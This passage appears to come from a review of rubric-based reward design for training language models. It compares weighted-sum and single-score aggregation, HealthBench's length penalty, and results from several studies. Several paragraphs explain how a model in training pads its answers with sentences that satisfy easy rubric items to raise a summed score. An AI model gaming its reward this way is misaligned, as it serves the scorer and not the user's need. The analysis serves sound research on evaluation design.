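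The model trained with explicit aggregation met more of the desirable items in its training rubrics than the one trained with implicit aggregation (89.6% against 72.9%), and its answers were about twice as long. The developers suggest that a judge giving one overall score stops raising it once further items no longer affect its assessment, whereas a sum rises with each additional item met. They chose implicit aggregation for their own model.

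### How the length adjustment works

HealthBench Professional adjusts each answer's score, which normally runs from 0 to 1, by its length:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000).

On a 100-point scale, an answer loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, and an answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points at the same rate. The developers used a steeper rate of 7.84 points for HealthBench Hard. This length adjustment explains how the explicit model could fall from first place to a score near zero.

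The reversal doesn't depend on those exact rates. Calculated from the HealthBench Hard scores, the average answer length was about 8,700 characters for the explicit model and about 4,400 for the implicit model. The explicit model led by 5.7 points before the adjustment, so any penalty above about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters would put it behind. On HealthBench Professional, the break-even rate is just under one point. Someone who wants every relevant fact and doesn't mind reading longer answers might still prefer the explicit model.

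Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) write in *MDIA* that the length penalty is based on the assumption that shorter answers may be more useful and pack in more information. They work for TietAI, which built a medical system and tested it on HealthBench Professional. Capping the main text at 3,000 characters cut the system's average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and its score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The cut reduced the length penalty by about 4.7 points, so if the reported scores include that penalty, the shorter answers must have lost about 3.6 points of rubric credit. The one-point gain is well within the margin of error. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the shorter answers scored lower, at 65.9 against 67.7, although a footnote in the paper reverses the two scores.

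A length penalty in a training reward would discourage padding, but it wouldn't stop a model from adding sentences to satisfy easy items. At the HealthBench Professional rate, a 150-character sentence lowers the score by 0.44 points, but it adds five if it satisfies one of 20 equally weighted items. The penalty is also the same for a useless sentence as for an equally long warning that could save the patient's life.

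### Why the rule matters less for fixed answers

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded in *From Structure to Validity* that the combining rule makes little difference. They kept the items and the judge's verdicts fixed and compared ways of combining the verdicts into a score for choosing the better of two answers. Plain weighted averages picked the preferred answer 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with another. Averaging first within groups of related items, adjusting the weights, or doing both gave between 71.3% and 73.3%.

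This agrees with the examination research, in which reweighting items rarely changed who passed. But all of Qian and colleagues' rules were averages, so strength on one item could always make up for weakness on another. They didn't test a rule that required every item in a group to be met. When they trained a model, they compared rubrics from different sources, not different ways of combining the items.

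Ranking existing answers is also an easier test of a scoring method than training a model with it. Suppose a weighted sum and a grouped score disagree about only two in every 100 pairs of ordinary answers. A ranking test will show almost no difference between them. But a model in training keeps producing new answers and repeats whatever scores higher. If the weighted sum scores a rare kind of answer too highly, the model can soon start producing it often.

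Even for fixed answers, how item scores enter the sum can matter a good deal. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give a degree of confidence for each item instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a judge's score rises by 20 points when an answer meets the first item but by only five for the second. The first item then counts four times as much, even though both have the same official weight.

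Fan and colleagues checked how often the totals put a whole set of answers in the right order. With one judge, Mistral-7B, adding the raw confidence scores ordered 75.3% of sets correctly. Converting each score to yes or no before adding cut this to 31.4%, probably because it produced many ties. Surprisingly, rescaling the scores so that every item counted equally also lowered the figure, to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in items the judge could barely distinguish. Limiting extreme scores worked best. But Fan and colleagues defined the right order by the number of items each answer truly met. They tested how well a noisy judge recovers that simple count, so their results can't show whether the count is a good measure of an answer.

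### Missing items or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to what the rubrics left out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes its decline mainly to adding up the item scores. Adding them up can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't do the same damage in every subject. The researchers trained separate models for four subjects and scored their answers on four general questions, such as whether the answer avoided repetition and dealt with the main request first. These questions measure appropriateness differently from the physicians' criteria.

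| Subject | Change after training with the weighted sum | Change after training with ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved even when the item scores were summed, and the researchers don't know why. The loss in dialogue came mostly from repetition and unhelpful material, and both judges preferred the trained model's answers overall. In science, changing only the combining rule recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, which also rewrites the items. Science rubrics had far fewer items than the others and included negative weights, so the effects of subject and rubric design can't be separated.

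The most useful evidence on the cause comes from an extra medical experiment. The researchers added one item to every rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group. These are the resulting scores on the physicians' criteria:

| Combining rule | Original items | With the extra item |
| --- | --- | --- |
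| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Under the weighted sum, adding the extra item recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 recovered by regrouping the original items without rewording them. The researchers don't count the item as part of their method because it covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. But adding it tests whether the lack of such an item caused the loss, and the result suggests that it partly did.

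Both explanations can hold at once, since padding goes unpenalised when no item forbids it and gains points when each item is scored separately. ProRubric addresses both problems, because its failure clauses can penalise faults that the original items didn't cover. The success of the single overall score is also ambiguous, because a judge that reads the whole answer may mark it down for rambling even if the rubric doesn't mention it. Word-for-word grouping is the cleanest test of the combining rule, and it suggests that summing the items accounts for about a third of the loss in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary the combining rule, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

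Even with the extra item and a single overall score, appropriateness was ten points below the untrained model's. The extra item may not have been specific enough, or the judge may have applied it badly. In a sample of the untrained model's answers that the training judge had marked as failing the item, DeepSeek rated 52% of the verdicts unjustified.
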